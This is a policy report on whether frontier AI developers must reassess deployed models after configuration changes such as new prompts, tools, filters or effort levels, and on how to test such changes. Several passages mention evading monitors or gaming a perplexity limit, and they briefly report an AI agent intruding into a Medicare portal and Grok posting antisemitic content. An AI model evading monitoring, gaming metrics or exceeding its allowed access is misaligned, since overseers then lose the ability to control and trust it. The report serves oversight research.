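California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it was the first US state law aimed specifically at frontier AI. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one.

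SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". The closest wording is in its definition of a frontier model, which counts the computing power used for "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both change the weights, which suggests that legislators were thinking of new weights. But this passage is about measuring training compute, and it doesn't define a modified version for reporting.

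The law mostly lets developers decide when a change requires a new report. A large developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, has to publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how it determines when it has modified a model enough to require one. A company's own definition can therefore bind it by law, and a company that counts new tools as a modification takes on a duty that a rival may not have. Smaller frontier developers also have to report substantial modifications, but they don't have to publish a framework, so outsiders may never learn what definition they use.

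A state agency is unlikely to supply a common definition. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covers. They replaced it with an annual report by the state's technology department, which can only recommend changes.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same phrase and doesn't define it either. As in California, large developers must publish a framework explaining how they decide when models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures", according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

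New York could still settle the matter by regulation. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes a new office in the state's financial regulator that can adopt rules to implement the act. The office could specify, for example, that giving a model control of a computer always counts as a substantial modification.

When a modification does count, both states require less than the EU. The developer must publish a report, and a large developer must include a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments. Whether it runs new tests depends on its own framework. The New York act does not cover companies that only build on other developers' models (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), so a bank that connects a terminal to someone else's model has no duties under it.

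### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has a voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, and a newer document written to meet legal requirements. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, explicitly covers a significant change in an existing model's deployment conditions if OpenAI's earlier reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. Its examples include letting customers fine-tune a model, releasing the weights, and adding significant new features. A browser or a terminal could well count as a significant new feature, but a new prompt or a small change in reasoning effort probably would not be covered unless it made the earlier reports inapplicable.

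The legal document is the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. It serves as OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the one it gives the EU. OpenAI follows the Code's general test in it, but its wording is narrower in several places:

| Subject | EU Code | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examples of changes that can require a new assessment | Further training, additional tools, more inference compute, changed use or integration | Further training that materially changes capabilities; use or integration into OpenAI's own systems that materially increases risk |
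| Trigger points for lighter tests | Suggestions include inference compute and affordances | An updated model, or reason to believe that the risk profile may have materially changed |
| Exception to the six-month update | Capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed | Capabilities have not materially changed |

The last difference has the clearest practical effect. If OpenAI gave an existing model access to users' email, the model's affordances would change but its capabilities, in the Code's sense, might not. OpenAI could then rely on this exception under its own wording, but not under the Code. OpenAI also says it "may" run the lighter tests "from time to time", whereas signatories of the Code commit to running them throughout a model's life. The full version that OpenAI gives the AI Office may be stricter than the public summary.

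OpenAI's framework has a more obvious gap under California's SB 53, which requires a large developer to describe how it decides that it has substantially modified a model. The framework contains no such test. Its passage on updating reports comes closest, but OpenAI limits that passage to models subject to the EU's AI Act. The Preparedness Framework's passage on deployment conditions could fill the gap, since OpenAI describes the two documents as working together, but OpenAI does not connect that passage to substantial modification under SB 53.

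### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI

Anthropic has moved from testing at set intervals to reporting at set intervals. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required it to reassess a model after a fourfold increase in effective training compute, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements. The second trigger could cover better prompts and harnesses as well as new weights. The interval was originally three months. Anthropic (2026) recounts that, after once finishing its tests three days late, it doubled the interval to avoid rushed work.

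The main instrument in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, is a Risk Report covering all of the company's publicly deployed models. Anthropic commits to publishing one every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes a separate risk analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For internal models that pose significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to publish the analysis.

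These triggers depend on comparing models, so a new tool for an existing model doesn't clearly activate them. If Anthropic had given Opus 4.5 a better harness and its score on some dangerous task had doubled, Anthropic would still not have released a new model. The next Risk Report should account for the improvement, but it could come up to six months later.

Anthropic addresses safeguards more explicitly. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic commits to either keep it in place or record and report noteworthy changes, usually in a later report. It also commits to make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. For weapons within reach of people with basic training, it promises filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. The loosening of Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026 would fall under these commitments.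 They allow Anthropic to make such a change before describing it publicly, whereas the EU Code requires a new assessment before release if the change materially undermines the company's justification.

Because this policy is voluntary, Anthropic uses a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53. When it published that framework, Anthropic also proposed a federal law under which developers would update system cards "if models are substantially modified". SB 53 also uses the phrase "substantially modified", and neither text defines it.

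Future of Life Institute (2025) listed the frameworks in force in November 2025, including version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's, from September, and xAI's, from August. Google DeepMind reassesses the risk of a later version of a model if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Adding a powerful new tool or a much larger token budget could meet this test if the company counts the result as a new version. Loosening a filter could not meet it, because that doesn't make the model more capable. Google DeepMind covers safeguards in a safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptable, and may revise it if monitoring after release shows a need.

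xAI relies more than most developers on benchmark scores, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes. Its August 2025 framework requires, for instance, that a system answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests on subjects such as biological weapons. xAI lists the system prompt and filters among the safeguards that help it to refuse such requests. A prompt edit could therefore push a system over the limit, and xAI would find out only if it ran the benchmark again. The framework sets a limit on the score but doesn't specify that a prompt edit, a new tool or a higher effort level requires a new measurement.

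### Each rule applied to each change

Throughout the table, the weights of the models that answer stay the same. The developer makes the change to its own released model in every row except the one on the Commission's guidelines. "Higher effort" and "looser filter" are more likely than their opposites to undermine an earlier judgement that the risk was acceptable.

| Rule | New prompt | Changed router | New tool | Higher effort | Looser filter |
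| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code: new full assessment | If material; disputed whether before release | If material; probably not before release | If material, before release | If material, before release | If material, before release |
| EU Code: lighter tests | Not among the suggested triggers | Not among the suggested triggers | Suggested trigger | Suggested trigger | Not among the suggested triggers |
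| Commission guidelines: a business becomes the provider | No | No | No | No | No |
| SB 53, and the RAISE Act from January 2027: new public report | Developer decides; unlikely | Developer decides; unlikely | Developer decides | Developer decides | Developer decides |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Only if earlier reports no longer apply | Only if earlier reports no longer apply | Yes, if significant and earlier reports no longer apply | Only if earlier reports no longer apply | Yes, if the safeguards report no longer applies |
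| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | If it materially undermines the case for release | If it materially undermines the case for release | If integration materially increases risk | If it materially undermines the case for release | If it materially undermines the case for release |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Later report, if a noteworthy safeguard change | Later report, if a noteworthy safeguard change | No clear trigger before the next Risk Report | No clear trigger before the next Risk Report | Later report, if noteworthy; minimum strength for weapons filters |
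| Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025) | Unlikely | Unlikely | If it adds meaningful capabilities | If performance rises materially | Possible revision of the safety case |
| xAI's framework (August 2025) | No specific trigger | No specific trigger | No specific trigger | No specific trigger | No specific trigger |

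## The argument for reassessment, premise by premise

Whether a developer ought to reassess a model it has not retrained is a separate question from whether any rule makes it do so. The case for reassessment has four premises:

1. A safety assessment supports claims about the system that people use.
2. That system's behaviour depends on its configuration as well as its weights.
3. Some configuration changes push risk past the margin that the assessment allowed for.
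4. Testing before release would catch enough of these changes to justify its cost.

If all four premises hold, a developer should reassess a system before making a change of this kind. The four-step form is this report's reconstruction of the argument. Neumann and colleagues defend the first two premises, and the EU Code's rule on material changes presupposes the third. Other arguments here that are not attributed to anyone are inferences from the evidence, not published positions.

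### Does an assessment describe the model or the system?

Neumann and colleagues hold that scrutiny should focus on how a system behaves where people use it. A test of the bare model measures the behaviour of something few people ever use.

*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, an unsigned position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, takes the opposite view. It criticises an early version of the EU Code for going beyond models to cover systems. It proposes limiting evaluation to what a company can do "exclusively at the model layer" and dropping the duty to evaluate a model for every deployment scenario relevant to a risk. The paper argues that the AI Act already has rules for high-risk systems, and that a model developer that monitors other companies' systems can violate their users' privacy.

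This complaint is reasonable for a bank's help desk, which the model's developer neither built nor controls, but it is much weaker for the developer's own chatbot. The Act's high-risk rules apply to particular uses, such as screening job applicants, so a general chatbot would often fall outside them. If the Code covered only the model alone, a new tool in that chatbot might get no scrutiny under either set of rules.

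Developers also rely on claims about the whole system when those claims support a release. Anthropic justified the public release of Fable 5 partly by pointing to its filters, which would not have counted if the assessment had covered only the model. A company that cites its filters as a reason for release has accepted that the assessment covers the system, so it cannot consistently say that a change to the filters is out of scope.

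### Weak control and large effects

Hardly anyone denies that configuration affects behaviour, but a sceptic can argue that it affects the important parts too little to matter. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that how well a model told safe requests from unsafe ones depended overwhelmingly on which model it was. Neumann and colleagues themselves say that system prompts only weakly guarantee behaviour. On this view, prompts have too little effect to justify testing every new one.

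A prompt that only weakly guarantees a behaviour can still do harm, because its effects are unpredictable. An instruction can fail to produce the behaviour its author wanted and still produce something the author never considered, as Grok's instructions did in 2025. Neumann and colleagues note that an instruction's effect can differ even between models of the same family, so a developer who tests a prompt only on its main model doesn't know how it affects the fallback model.

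The sceptic is right that configuration doesn't affect every property equally, so a change can make one test result outdated while another is still valid. A new safety prompt probably changes how often a model refuses, but it has little effect on what the model knows about chemistry.

### Pacing AI by a property of the weights

If a single measurement of the weights could show how dangerous a system was, its configuration would matter much less. OpenAI proposed such a measurement in November 2026, though its purpose was to help AI companies slow down together.

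Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that companies should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower number is better. Take a sample of N tokens, and let p₁ to p_N be the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. The model's loss L is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

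and its perplexity is e^L. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a particular milestone. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed the idea on 30 November and called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not propose a first limit or say who would check compliance, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

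This proposal uses the model's perplexity at the end of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. At that point the model has no tools, filters or system prompt. If OpenAI later gave the finished model a terminal, removed its filters and multiplied its token limit by 50, the recorded perplexity would not change. A perplexity limit can still be suitable for pacing training, but developers can't use it to decide when to reassess a deployed system.

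Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, praised OpenAI for sharing its data and published Anthropic's own loss curve. But he objected that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches a model to write code, solve scientific problems and act as an assistant. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures he used. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks:

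| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound.

Kaplan has two more objections, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. First, a company could adjust its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Second, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

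*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) illustrates the first of these with a model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, because −ln 0 is infinite, although it could be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but subtler ones might exist. Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit, because slowing one source of progress is better than slowing none and companies could add other limits later. Pachocki had also listed advances outside pretraining among the problems with his proposal.

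Kaplan's figures are evidence about further training, which changes the weights, so they don't directly show that configuration matters. They may partly reflect it, since o1 and o3 also spend more computing power on reasoning before they answer. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* also has difficulty separating the effects of further training and configuration. He fitted a line to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models whose pretrained versions had equal perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. A perplexity limit could therefore at most halve the speed of progress, though Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for closed models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, makes a similar but more informal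 estimate, writing that perplexity misses at least half the picture and that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

A perplexity limit would also change what companies work on. Kaplan expects them to turn to reinforcement learning, and the same incentive applies to everything else that perplexity doesn't measure, including better harnesses, longer reasoning and more attempts per task. Ivanov says further training and computing power at run time might become the only practical ways to improve. If companies adopted a limit, a larger share of new risk would come from configuration changes, so rules about reassessment would matter more.

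Training compute has a similar weakness as a measure. According to Faisal, Anthropic disclosed that it trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If that figure covers all the training that California's SB 53 counts, most of the 2026 models fall below the law's threshold.

Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These come closer than loss to describing the system people use. Whether a model can evade monitoring depends on the monitor as well as the model, and a developer can replace a monitor without touching the weights. OpenAI's proposal also depends on the monitor, because it makes the ability to monitor AI a condition for crossing each limit. A company could meet that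 condition with a good monitor, train a stronger model, and then weaken the monitor to save money. The model's perplexity would still be within the agreed limit, but the company would no longer have the monitoring that justified allowing the model.

### The ceiling argument

The best objection to the premise that configuration changes can push risk past the margin is that good testers have already tested riskier configurations. Suppose they remove a model's safeguards, give it a terminal, a browser and a very large token budget, and find that it cannot carry out a serious cyberattack. It should also fail with fewer tools and a smaller budget. If testers have brought out the most a model can do, every later change falls inside the tested range and needs no new test.

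Anthropic reasoned this way when it used results from the unfiltered Mythos 5 as an upper limit for Fable 5, and the EU Code's elicitation rules encourage the approach. For a change that reduces the resources available to the model, such as a lower token limit, the argument fully answers the question of dangerous capabilities.

For other changes, it depends on whether the testers found the most the model can do. A model that fails a test might still pass with methods the testers didn't try, so OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound. It adds safety margins and records foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting a risk may no longer hold. One such condition could be that someone publishes a harness that doubles the model's score on a cyber test.

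Published tests from 2025 suggest that a model's real maximum could be far above its tested level. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI reported results over 12 attempts for its cyber challenges, Google DeepMind made between 10 and 50 attempts in its cyber tests, and Anthropic reported five-attempt results for a virology test. If a model has an independent 2% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it has a 78% chance of failing all of 12 attempts and a 36% chance of failing all of 50. A criminal who made 500 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

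Testers are less likely to miss an ability when they have many tasks. With 40 tasks of this difficulty and 12 attempts at each, they would expect the model to solve about nine and would not conclude that it was incapable. The risk is greatest in long, expensive tests, such as a simulated attack on a whole company network, because testers can run only a few of them.

New tools, larger token budgets and better harnesses can also raise a system's maximum capability after testing ends. The developer may have tested with the best tools and harness available in June, but by December its customers may have better ones.

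Even a perfect ceiling would cover only capability. In July 2025, the retired instructions changed how often Grok praised Hitler, but a capability test would have given the same result with and without them, because any modern chatbot is able to write such praise.

If testers set a ceiling for propensity by taking the worst behaviour they can provoke with any prompt, the ceiling will be roughly the same as the model's capability. With safeguards removed and hostile instructions added, a model may do nearly anything it is able to do. The developer can learn little from such a ceiling about what the system will do under the prompt that real users get. Propensity results therefore have to come with a description of the configurations they cover.

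A capability ceiling is less reassuring the more dangerous the model is. If a model cannot help anyone make a new kind of chemical weapon, it hardly matters whether it would agree to. Once it can, the case for release depends on refusals, filters and access controls, most of which a developer can alter without retraining. In June 2026, Anthropic's model was in the first position for new kinds of chemical weapon and in the second for known kinds. As models improve, the ceiling argument will justify exempting fewer configuration changes from testing.

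Small changes can also add up. Suppose an edit raises the rate of unsafe answers by 5%, too little for an ordinary test to detect. Twelve such edits would raise it by about 80%, but a developer who compared each version only with the one before would never see a problem. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests "drift bounds" for future models that learn during use, which would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that testers evaluated. Developers can apply the same idea to configuration by comparing each new version with the last one they assessed.

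### What testing first would cost

A company that edits its prompts often cannot assess every change in full. The EU Code's figure for most evaluations is at least 20 business days. At that rate, an assessment of the instructions xAI added to Grok over the weekend of 4 July 2025 would have run until about 1 August, but xAI had made at least four more changes to Grok's instructions by 15 July. A company that edited its prompt 50 times a year and assessed each edit for 20 business days would have four assessments running at any time, each on a version that later edits had already replaced.

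The Code avoids most of this by requiring a new assessment only for material changes and letting developers reuse results that still apply. But someone has to decide which changes are material, often before there is any evidence. Anthropic's instruction to keep Claude Code's answers short looked minor until a wider set of tests showed otherwise. A rule that covers only material changes therefore needs a way to identify them that takes less work than a full assessment.

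Assessments also compete with other safety work for the same people. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* argues that reports due every six months would divert engineers and researchers into redundant paperwork, though it doesn't estimate the hours involved. It favors updates when a model's risk profile shifts substantially, which is close to the conclusion of the argument for reassessment. Its main objections are to fixed dates and to testing whole systems.

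Delay is most harmful when the change is a safety repair, such as OpenAI's emergency edit to GPT-4o's prompt in April 2025. Exempting repairs from reassessment would avoid this delay, but a developer can describe almost any change as a repair. A narrower exemption would cover only a return to a configuration the developer has already assessed, since the earlier results still apply.

That exemption would have to cover only complete configurations, because an instruction that was harmless with an earlier model and tools may be harmful with newer ones. When xAI's retired instructions came back into use in July 2025, for example, the rest of the system had changed since they were retired.

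The benefit of testing first depends on how quickly the developer would otherwise notice a problem. Suppose a developer makes 100 changes a year, two of them harmful, and its tests catch half of the harmful ones. Testing everything then stops one harmful change a year. Those 100 tests prevent one day of harm if the developer would otherwise have noticed and reversed that change within a day, or two months of harm if it would have taken two months.

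Real delays vary about as much, from 16 hours for Grok's antisemitic posts to the 54 days before OpenAI documented its agent's intrusion into the Medicare portal. Anyone on X could see Grok's posts, but no user was watching the agent.

### Which harms can a developer undo?

A company that can restore yesterday's prompt in minutes might do better to release changes quickly, watch closely and reverse any that go wrong. This approach suits changes to configuration better than changes to weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that an operator can delete a harmful document that a model looks up, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the model's weights.

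Reversing a change does not always reverse its effects, however:

| Harm | What restoring the old configuration achieves | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals of harmless requests | Ends them | Lost time, though users can ask again |
| Hateful public posts | Prevents new ones | Copies of the old posts, and their effect on people who read them |
| Files deleted by an agent | Protects the other files | The loss, unless the owner has a backup |
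| Stolen emails and passwords | Prevents further theft | The thief keeps the emails, though the owner can change the passwords |
| Harmful advice to a person in crisis | Protects later users | Any injury or death |
| Instructions for making a weapon | Prevents further answers | The recipient keeps them |

Monitoring a change and quickly reversing it if it fails works well for the cases in the first row. In the last two rows, even one failure can be unacceptable, and a developer who finds it an hour later can only limit the damage.

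OpenAI says that many risks from harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, are "best addressed through system level mitigations" like monitoring after release, rather than tests before it. This is reasonable because one persuasive political message looks much the same whether its author is a volunteer or a foreign intelligence service. The harm comes from thousands of coordinated messages, which a company can see in its traffic but not in a laboratory test. But an election result is hard to reverse, so monitoring has to find the campaign before voting day.

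The premise that testing first is worthwhile therefore holds for some changes and fails for others. It is strongest for changes that could cause permanent harm without anyone noticing, such as loosening a biology filter or giving a browser to an agent that reads private email. It is weakest for an edit to a chatbot's tone, because the likely faults are visible and mostly repairable. Even a change in tone can do more harm when the system posts publicly, as Grok's account on X showed. The alternative, releasing a change and reversing it if problems appear, works only if the company monitors its system and can restore the old configuration quickly, which it can practise beforehand.

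### Changes that the developer doesn't make

Even a perfect rule for model developers would not cover the many changes that other people make. A bank can rewrite its help desk's prompt, a user can connect a mailbox, and a hobbyist can build a new harness, often without the developer knowing.

This is an objection to relying on developers alone, but developers still control the changes that reach the most people at once, such as those to the default prompt, the filters and the effort level in a popular chatbot. A single edit by OpenAI can affect far more conversations than a bank's edit to its help-desk chatbot.

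The duty to test could also fall on whoever connects the tool. The bank knows what its payment system permits and can check whether a hostile email could make the help desk send money. But it lacks the experts and the unfiltered model it would need to test for help with weapons. It would be sensible for the bank to test what its own tools add, and for the developer to test what the model can do when generously equipped. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* proposes that developers investigate reports from the businesses that build on their models. Developers could also learn from these reports that a business had started to use a model differently.

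The case for monitoring and fast reversal assumes that the developer can still intervene. When a customer connects a dangerous tool through the API, the developer may not know, but it can suspend the customer's access once it finds out. After a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can remove the filters, attach a terminal and raise the token limit, and the developer can't reverse these changes or withdraw the copies people have downloaded. It therefore has to test the effects of such changes before release.

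## Matching the amount of testing to the change

A developer that runs its own system can sort changes by risk and test each group differently, rather than assessing every change in full or testing only new weights. Suppose it makes 100 changes a year, and a full assessment occupies a team for 20 business days. Assessing every change in full would take 2,000 days. If 80 changes need half a day each, 17 need five days and three need the full 20, the total is 185 days. This is safe only if the developer sorts the changes correctly, which it has to do before it has any test results.

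### Declaring a tested range

Sorting is easier if the developer writes down, at the end of an assessment, which configurations the results cover. For an invented customer-service chatbot, this declaration of the tested range might look like this:

| Part of the system | Inside the tested range | Outside it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt | New dates, prices and product names | New persona; any edit to the safety instructions |
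| Tools | Searching help pages; looking up orders | Issuing refunds; web browsing; a terminal |
| Reasoning | Low to high effort, up to 200,000 tokens per request | Reasoning off; higher token limits |
| Filters | The tested filter, at the tested threshold or a stricter one | A retrained filter; a looser threshold |
| Models | The main model and its fallback | Any other model |

A change inside the range needs a quick check. Software compares the complete configuration, including all the text that reaches the model, with the declaration, then runs a short set of tests to catch mistakes. A change outside the range needs new evidence.

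A similar idea appears in *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote for an imaginary developer. In its version of the EU Code's shortcut for similarly safe models, light tests only have to confirm that a model "remains within established bounds". The framework also lists material changes to a model's "configurations" as grounds for a full assessment. METR offers it as an example, not necessarily as an ideal policy.

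Three prompts, four sets of tools, four effort levels and two filter settings make 96 configurations. Testers can't run every test on all of them, so for each risk they have to pick the settings where that risk is likely to be highest. For dangerous capabilities, those are usually the most tools, the largest token budget and no filters. For refusals, that may be the lowest effort level.

Testers who misjudge how much testing a change needs can miss a large problem. For *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (October 2026), Jerry Kaplan of Stanford trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour on unrelated questions looked normal until 90% of the training advice was harmful. With the same weights but reasoning switched off, its behaviour got steadily worse as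 the harmful share rose. An operator who tested this model only with reasoning on, and later turned reasoning off to save money, would have exposed an existing fault. Kaplan recommends testing both settings. He studied only two small models and caused the fault deliberately, so the size of the effect in commercial models is unknown.

New jailbreaks and better harnesses can make a declared range out of date, so the declaration needs an expiry date and a list of events that would end it sooner.

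### From a second reader to a full reassessment

The easiest step is to have a second person read the change before it goes live. That person can catch unauthorised edits, typing errors and instructions that plainly contradict each other, but can't reliably predict how a model will respond to a sentence. Reviewers also need to see the surrounding code. After Anthropic found the bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning, it ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change again. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

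Automated regression tests come next, a fixed set of cases that the developer runs after every change to compare the results with earlier ones. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes building the set from a product's main uses and past failures, and running it automatically whenever the model version, the prompt templates or the ranking of retrieved documents changes. The tests check for new factual errors, weaker refusals or leaks of sensitive data, and the answers don't have to match the old ones word for word.

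In ordinary software, one failed test means something has broken. A language model can give a different answer each time, so one failure may be chance, while an average over all the tests can hide a serious fault in one area. *CASPER* (2026), a method for choosing which regression tests to run, follows an earlier proposal to track "slices", or groups of closely related cases. In a preliminary run by Jerry Kaplan on seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score stayed the same even though two of the seven had clearly shifted, which is a reason to track slices.

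Regression tests miss failures that nobody thought to include, and they can miss small shifts that don't yet alter a decision. In *Instruction Bleed*, Lin and Liu (2026) studied an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that scores how well a candidate's background fits a job, from 1 to 5. When they added one irrelevant entry to a shared file of rules, the average score rose from 2.72 to 2.89. None of the agent's recommendations changed, so a test that checked only recommendations would have passed. Adding 200 lines about evaluating recipes had no detectable effect, which suggests that the length of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. The study covered only 12 job descriptions, and the true shift could be from 0.03 to 0.31.

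If the tests show a problem, the developer can remove lines of the prompt one at a time to find the cause. This works when one line is responsible, but if two lines each cause the same fault, removing either one leaves the fault in place. Some faults occur only when two lines act together. Anthropic said that its limit on the length of Claude Code's answers hurt coding "in combination with other prompt changes". A 30-line prompt has 435 pairs of lines. OpenClaw, a free agent program, has over 10,000 add-on skills written by users, which make about 50 million pairs. Lin and Liu suggest testing a sample of pairs, weighted towards those with the highest risk.

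A gradual release tests the change in real use. The developer gives it to perhaps 1% of users and compares them with everyone else over the same days, which separates the effect of the change from ordinary swings in feedback. The developer should hold the release at that level for a while, because some faults take time to appear. The bug in Claude Code affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a shorter trial could not have revealed it. A gradual release may still fail to reveal misuse, since the people most likely to exploit a weakness may not be in the trial.

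Monitoring continues after the change reaches all users, and it works best if the developer decides in advance which results will prompt action. Suppose automated graders check 10,000 conversations a day and normally find about ten unsafe answers. If the developer investigates whenever the graders find 20 or more in a day, chance alone will cause about one false alarm a year. If a change doubles the true rate, the chance of an alarm is about 53% on any one day and 90% within three days. Whatever the threshold, this method can't detect unsafe answers that the graders don't recognise as unsafe.

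When monitoring detects a problem, the developer can restore the old configuration. This is simplest if the developer releases one change at a time. In early April 2026, Claude Code had both a lower default effort and the bug that deleted reasoning, so undoing only one of them would still have left some users with worse answers.

A full reassessment means repeating the capability tests, having experts attack the safeguards again and reconsidering whether the risk is acceptable. It can reveal that a new tool makes a dangerous task possible, which a short set of regression tests would probably miss. But it takes weeks, and the number of trials limits how precise its results are.

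### How many trials a test needs

Suppose a system solves 70% of its tasks and a change lowers this to 67%. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. If each version attempts its own set of independent tasks, the number of tasks each version needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) / 0.03² ≈ 3,750

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Detecting a fall to 60% would take only about 350 tasks per version, but detecting a fall to 69% would take about 33,000. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed.

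Anthropic's length limit caused a 3% drop on one test, so 3% is a realistic size for the effect of a harmful change. Long hacking tasks cost an average of $10 an attempt in the British AI Security Institute's tests. At that price, 3,750 attempts on each of two versions would cost $75,000. Finding 3,750 distinct hacking tasks would probably be harder than paying for the attempts.

Developers can save effort by giving both versions the same questions, because the comparison then cancels out differences in difficulty between questions. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), 969 questions are enough to detect a three-point difference. The example assumes that testers can read the probability of the right answer directly from the model, which doesn't work if the model reasons first. When answers vary at random, Miller's formula and assumptions give about 3,900 questions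 with one answer each, or about 1,260 with ten answers each, which is more than three times as many answers in total.

The questions also have to be independent. In DROP, a reading test, many questions are about the same passage, so a model that misreads the passage gets several wrong at once. For one Anthropic model, Miller found that allowing for this made the margin of error three times as wide. Narrowing it to its original width would take about nine times as many questions.

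Running more tests raises the chance of a false alarm. If a developer runs 20 unrelated tests on an unchanged system, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 64% chance of at least one. It can require stronger evidence, so that each test has only a 0.25% chance of a false alarm, but each test then needs about 1.9 times as many tasks. The same correction matters when people compare many models. *evalci* (2026), a free program for such calculations, reanalysed one public leaderboard and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

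A test may find no difference because it is too small to detect one. With 200 separate tasks per version, two identical scores of 70% would still be compatible with a true fall of about nine points. Jerry Kaplan wants testers to report how large a change they could have missed, and to compare two samples from the same unchanged model to see how much apparent change is noise. In his experiments, most of the noise came from the model rather than from the AI that graded its answers, so adding questions improved precision more than a better grader would have.

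Rare, severe failures are the hardest to rule out. If a system fails in none of N independent trials, its true failure rate is below about 3/N, with 95% confidence. After 300,000 trials without a failure, the rate could still be about 1 in 100,000, and a chatbot that handled ten million similar requests a day could fail about 100 times a day. The limit holds only if the trials resemble real requests, and attackers look for requests that the testers didn't try. For such failures, a developer has to rely partly on other evidence, such as whether the model has the ability to cause the harm at all.

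### Safety cases that change with the system

Developers need somewhere to keep these different kinds of evidence and to record which of them each change affects. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, propose a safety case for systems that keep changing. Most of them work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The main claim is that "AI system X remains acceptably safe after update U". Four things support it:

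- the developer followed a formal procedure for making and reversing changes
- the new version does not score significantly worse than the old one on safety tests
- live safety measurements stay within limits that the developer set in advance
- a record shows who checked and approved the updated argument

Every piece of evidence has a date and a link to earlier versions. When a developer loosens a filter, it can see which claims depend on that filter and reassess only those. The claim that the model can't make a new kind of weapon would still hold, because it doesn't depend on the filter.

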